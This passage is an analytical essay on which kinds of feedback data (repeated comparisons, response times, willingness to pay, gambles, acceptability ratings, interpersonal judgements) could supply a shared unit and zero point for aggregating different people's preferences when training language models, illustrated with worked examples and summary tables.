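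Centring removes the effect of adding a constant to the scores, but the result still depends on the choice of reference. Wang and colleagues used the reference in place of a weight when they combined the two properties. Lowering it for one property makes that property easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on the other. If the two properties were Ann and Ben, lowering Ann's reference would direct training towards Ben. Using the 85th percentile for each person would not avoid the choice, because it treats Ann and Ben as equally well served by their own 85th-percentile responses. Ann might find nearly all of the base model's answers excellent while Ben finds nearly all of them useless, and the rule would still assign zero to the 85th-percentile response for each of them.

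## What further data would supply the missing unit and zero point?

Comparisons between pairs of responses don't determine a unit that holds across all of one person's comparisons, because she may be more consistent on some topics than on others. They also don't determine a unit shared between people, a zero point, or anyone's attitude to risk. Developers could collect other kinds of data, but most would supply only one of these four things.

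### Asking each person more than once

In an example from Halpern and colleagues, response X gives everyone a utility of 2, while response Y gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average utilities are equal, but Nash welfare is higher for X because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. If each person makes only one comparison, each response wins half the comparisons, just as it would if everyone were indifferent, so we can't even tell from the data which response is divisive.

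*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a related ambiguity. When raters have to pick a winner, an even split may reflect lasting differences between people, ties they couldn't report, or both.

Asking each person the same question twice helps. If each person picks their preferred response 73% of the time, their two answers will match 61% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone is indifferent.

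*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) models a person's utility for a response as a weighted sum of the response's features, with weights that vary from person to person. In the paper's main model, people always choose the response with the higher utility. The paper proves that two comparisons per person then identify the whole distribution of weights, provided developers can find pairs of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. Suppose half the population likes humour and the other half dislikes it equally. Every comparison splits evenly, as it would if people disagreed about bullet points instead, so one comparison per person can't distinguish the two cases. If each person answers two questions about humour, those who choose the funny response once will choose it again, which shows that the disagreement is about humour.

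Asking people to choose the best of three responses also reveals more than asking them to compare two. In Zhong and colleagues' example, the two halves of the population rank A, B and C in opposite orders, with B in the middle. If people always choose the response they score higher, every pairwise comparison splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But nobody would pick B as the best of the three, whereas an indifferent population would pick it a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, best-of-three choices identify essentially everything in a model of this general kind. They also report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis found one comparison per person insufficient when people choose by the Bradley-Terry model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises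 that work as a case for three-way or otherwise richer feedback.

Halpern and colleagues can conclude that identifying the distribution makes it possible to optimise any social welfare function only because the models already contain a shared unit and zero point.

The unit in Ge and colleagues' model comes from requiring the squares of each person's weights to add up to 1. If Ben cared twice as much about everything, his choices would stay the same, and the model would give him the same weights as before. This requirement has the same effect as giving everyone's utilities equal variance over responses spread evenly in all directions. Because they average utilities that are already normalised, Ge and colleagues can recover the population's average from one comparison per person, even though Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) say in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*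 that learning the average utility from anonymous comparisons is impossible.

The zero comes from the weighted sum, which gives everyone a utility of 0 for a response whose features are all 0. Adding a personal constant to each person's utility would not affect their choices, because the constant cancels out when responses are compared. The table shows what such a constant does in the case where one response gives everyone 2. Ann represents the half who get 3 from Y, and Ben represents the half who get 1.

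| Constant added to Ben's utilities | X (Ann, Ben) | Y (Ann, Ben) | Sums (X, Y) | Products (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 4, 4 | 4, 3: X wins |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 5, 5 | 6, 6: tie |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 8, 9: Y wins |

Ann and Ben would give the same answers in all three rows, however many questions we asked. More comparisons therefore show how preferences vary across the population, but not who is worse off.

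Ge and colleagues also prove that one graded comparison per person, in which people say whether they strongly prefer one response, almost always identifies the distribution. This result relies on another assumption about how people compare, namely that everyone uses "strongly" for the same difference in utility.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a boundary, *b* for one option or −*b* for the other. The total drifts at a rate *v*, the difference in utility. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note that the chance of choosing the first option is the logistic function of 2*bv*. So if we ignore response times, this is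 the Bradley-Terry model with η = 2*b*. A cautious person has a high boundary, so they choose slowly and consistently.

The times let us separate *b* from *v*. When the person chooses, the total is either *b* or −*b*, and its average is *b* tanh(*bv*). Since the total drifts at rate *v*, its average must also be *v* multiplied by the average time. The average time is therefore

*b* tanh(*bv*)/*v*.

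Ann picks X over Y 88% of the time whether she gains 2 units from X and has an η of 1, or gains 1 unit and has an η of 2. But she takes 0.19 units of time on average to choose in the first case and 0.76, four times as long, in the second.

Response times can also help with pooled data. In the earlier example, 60 people prefer X by 2 and 40 prefer Y by 4, and their choices look the same as those of 100 people who all prefer X by 0.14. Their response times differ, however. With η = 1, the 60 average 0.19 units of time and the 40 average 0.12, while the uniform population averages about 0.25. Echenique and colleagues show how to use this difference when each person answers once and anonymously. They count each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight based on its response time (large for quick choices), and average the results. With enough data, this average approaches the population's mean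 difference in utility, which removes the distortion that limits every method based on choices alone.

Their proof requires everyone to have the same boundary, which they call "tantamount to assuming a common temperature in Bradley–Terry", meaning the same η. The method also recovers only the average, which is enough for the utilitarian rule but not for a prioritarian one.

With many timed choices from each person, developers could estimate each person's boundary separately. But the model would still measure utility relative to the noise in the evidence, which it sets to the same level for everyone. Suppose Ann reads and thinks twice as fast as Ben but has the same preferences and makes the same choices. Fitting the model to her response times would make her utility differences look 1.41 times as large as his.

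Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They estimated how much weight people put on money and delay, then compared the direction of the result with the average of separate estimates for each participant. With 5,000 choices, the new method was about 4 degrees off that average, a small improvement on the standard method's 6 or 7. The average gave more weight to participants who chose more consistently, because the separate estimates were Bradley-Terry fits.

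Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank method makes weaker assumptions. It groups comparisons by annotator, ranks the comparisons within each group from fastest to slowest, and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to those ranked higher. Each ranking ends with a dummy entry whose gap is fixed at 0, which trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one in every comparison. If a group has only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

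In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry training with 61–83% of the data. A version trained on shuffled response times did not show the same improvement, so the gains came from the times themselves. However, these times were simulated, and the test on language models inferred preference strength from agreement between annotators instead.

ResponseRank is robust to differences in speed because it never compares one person's response times with another's. If Ben took three times as long over everything, his ranking would stay the same. ResponseRank can therefore improve estimates of the relative sizes of score gaps, but it can't supply a unit shared between people.

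Both methods also have a problem that affects choice rates. The speed of a choice partly measures how easy the choice is, so raters may quickly reject a misspelt name even if they think the mistake is trivial.

### Willingness to pay

Asking people how much they would pay for the better response separates how much the difference matters to them from how easily they can tell which response is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that training needs such data because records of which response won can't resolve trade-offs between prompts.

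Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only records of which response a person prefers can always select the language model that person most prefers. Suppose one model gives better medical advice and another writes a better birthday greeting. Two people might agree on which response is better for each prompt, but one might care more about the advice and the other more about the greeting. Their comparisons would be identical, so an algorithm must choose the same model for both and will be wrong about one of them. Training does make such trade-offs in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. By the end, the model fitted 27% of them worse than it had at the start.

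Whitfill and Slocum hired five people to judge over 25,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, the labellers chose the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. No money changed hands. In a variant, they valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The labellers reported that naming an amount made each judgement take roughly 6–10% longer. Whitfill and Slocum then adapted DPO so that the gap between two responses' implied scores would match the stated amount.

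The error in predicting amounts not in the model's training data was 55.92% lower than with ordinary DPO. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the labellers' data.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response chosen | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response chosen, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
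| Preferred response chosen, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The new method did better where the labellers thought more was at stake and worse on style, as intended. But some of this evidence is circular, because a model trained on stated amounts should predict them better than one that never saw any. The lower error therefore shows that the labels contain a learnable pattern, but not that they measure strength of preference correctly. The result weighted by stated amount has the same weakness.

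A smaller experiment provides a more independent test. Labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred overall. The method using stated amounts selected a model they liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. This supports the claim that the amounts help with trade-offs between prompts. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the difference.

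They also claim that their data contradict the Bradley-Terry model, because the distribution of stated amounts is more peaked and has thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This doesn't follow. In the model, a person's errors produce a logistic curve when she compares the same pair repeatedly. The model doesn't restrict how utility differences vary from one pair to another, which depends on the pairs that developers choose. Their better argument is that raters would reject a spelling mistake about as reliably as dangerous medical advice.

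The study doesn't solve the problem of comparing people, and Whitfill and Slocum say that they are modelling a single preference, the developer's. Before combining the labellers' amounts, they divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, so the shared unit comes from equalising variance rather than from money. They justify this by a theorem that multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the preference they represent unchanged. That is true of one person's scores, but dividing different people's amounts by different constants can change which option has the higher total. Suppose Ann would pay $4 to get X instead of Y, and Ben would pay $2 to get Y instead of X. If their standard deviations are $4 and $1, X wins by 4 to 2 in dollars, but Y wins by 2 to 1 after the division.

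Leaving the amounts in dollars would favour the rich. Suppose each person's utility is the logarithm of their wealth, and Ann has four times as much wealth as Ben. She would then pay about four times as much as he would for the same small gain in utility. Developers could correct for this by estimating how much utility each person gains from an extra dollar, but that requires the comparison they hoped money would provide. Giving everyone the same budget of tokens instead would equalise their influence, regardless of how much each person had at stake.

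Stated amounts also provide no zero, since people pay to move from one response to another.

### Gambles over responses

Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work could infer strength of preference from choices between lotteries. With a standard gamble, developers would learn that Ann wants a specific answer only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. Her Bradley-Terry scores imply a threshold of 33%.

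Gambles also let us compare prompts without using money. Ann could say whether she prefers a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of a good answer about tax or the same increase for baking. Whitfill and Slocum show that if a person's preferences between language models satisfy the vNM axioms, her scores share one unit across all prompts, with a separate arbitrary constant for each prompt. The shared unit would prevent the mistake of training the model to improve baking answers at the expense of more important tax answers.

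The resulting numbers still combine strength of preference with attitude to risk, and they contain no information about Ben. They may also be unreliable, because people often change their choices between gambles when asked again.

### Acceptable or unacceptable

A natural way to set a zero point is to show people one response at a time and ask whether it is acceptable. Some training methods, such as KTO, already use binary ratings of single responses. If a person's ratings follow a logistic rule, we can set her zero at the point where she accepts a response half the time. Her score for any response is then the natural logarithm of the odds that she accepts it.

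Suppose these ratings produce the scores used earlier. Ann's are 4 for X and 1 for Y, and Ben's are 1 for X and 3 for Y, so leximin selects X. If Ann were more tolerant and accepted both responses more often, her scores might rise to 9 for X and 6 for Y, and leximin would select Y.

Ann loses priority because she is easier to please. Perhaps she is better served than Ben, or perhaps she has lower standards. We can't tell which from her ratings, so although they give her a zero point, we don't know that it marks the same level as Ben's. People who expect poor service would be especially likely to lose out, and anyone could gain priority by calling more responses unacceptable.

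Longer rating scales don't supply the missing unit or zero point. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a response rated 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times worse than one rated 5, and they cite evidence that annotators are often unsure how to put a number on success. It might work better to ask about consequences, such as whether the person would have been better off without any answer. That gives the zero a clearer meaning, but it still only compares outcomes with a reference and doesn't measure how well off anyone is.

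### Judgements that compare people

The most direct way to learn how Ann's gains compare with Ben's is to have a judge read about both people's situations and say whether Ann gains more from X than Ben gains from Y. Adler and Decancq imagine a deliberator who makes such comparisons, and this method would collect them from real people as data.

Suppose Ann's scores favour X by 2, Ben's favour Y by 1, and a judge says that Ben's gain is twice as large as Ann's. One point on Ben's scale then equals four on Ann's. If Ann's η is 2 and Ben's is 0.5, this conversion is correct, and the judge didn't need to know either value.

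Developers could check such judgements against each other. If one of Ben's points is worth four of Ann's, and one of Ann's is worth three of Cara's, then one of Ben's should be worth twelve of Cara's. These links also mean that a judge would only need to compare each person with the same reference person, rather than compare every pair.

Judges will disagree, so their answers must be aggregated too. Suppose one judge says that a point of Ann's is worth two of Ben's, and another says it is worth half of one. The ordinary average makes Ann's point worth 1.25 of Ben's, but averaging the same answers the other way round makes Ben's point worth 1.25 of Ann's, which is a contradiction. The geometric mean makes the points equal in value in both directions. Someone must still decide which judges to ask and how much weight each should get.

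Judges would probably disagree a lot. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs used to check their consistency with each other, even though they were judging the same text and didn't have to imagine anyone else's life. Judges may also misjudge people unlike themselves. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, well-off users might underestimate how much a low-income student loses when a chatbot stops mentioning Pell Grants. Detailed descriptions of people's circumstances could reduce such errors, but would sacrifice some privacy.

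Judges could compare levels as well as gains, by saying whether Ann with response X would be worse off than Ben with response Y. Enough of these answers would give leximin the shared ordinal scale it needs. Combined with comparisons of gains, these answers would also align people's zeros well enough for the Kolm-Pollak rule, once someone had chosen λ. The Atkinson rule would also need a judgement about which level of well-being should count as zero.

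The table lists what each kind of data would determine if people answered carefully and the model of their answers were correct. "One person's unit" means a unit that stays the same across all of that person's comparisons.

| Data | One person's unit | Shared unit | Zero | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison per person | No | No | No | No |
| Several comparisons, or best of three | Only if η is constant | No, the models assume one | No, the models assume one | No |
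| Choices with response times | Yes, if the evidence is always equally noisy | Only if it is equally noisy for everyone | No | No |
| Willingness to pay | Yes, in money | Only with a judgement about what money is worth to each person | No | No |
| Gambles over responses | Yes, on the vNM scale | No | No | Yes, combined with strength of preference |
| Acceptable or unacceptable | No | No | One for each person, shared only if standards match | No |
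| Judgements comparing people's gains | No | Yes | No | No |
| Judgements comparing people's levels | No | No | Aligns people's zeros if their units are already shared | No |
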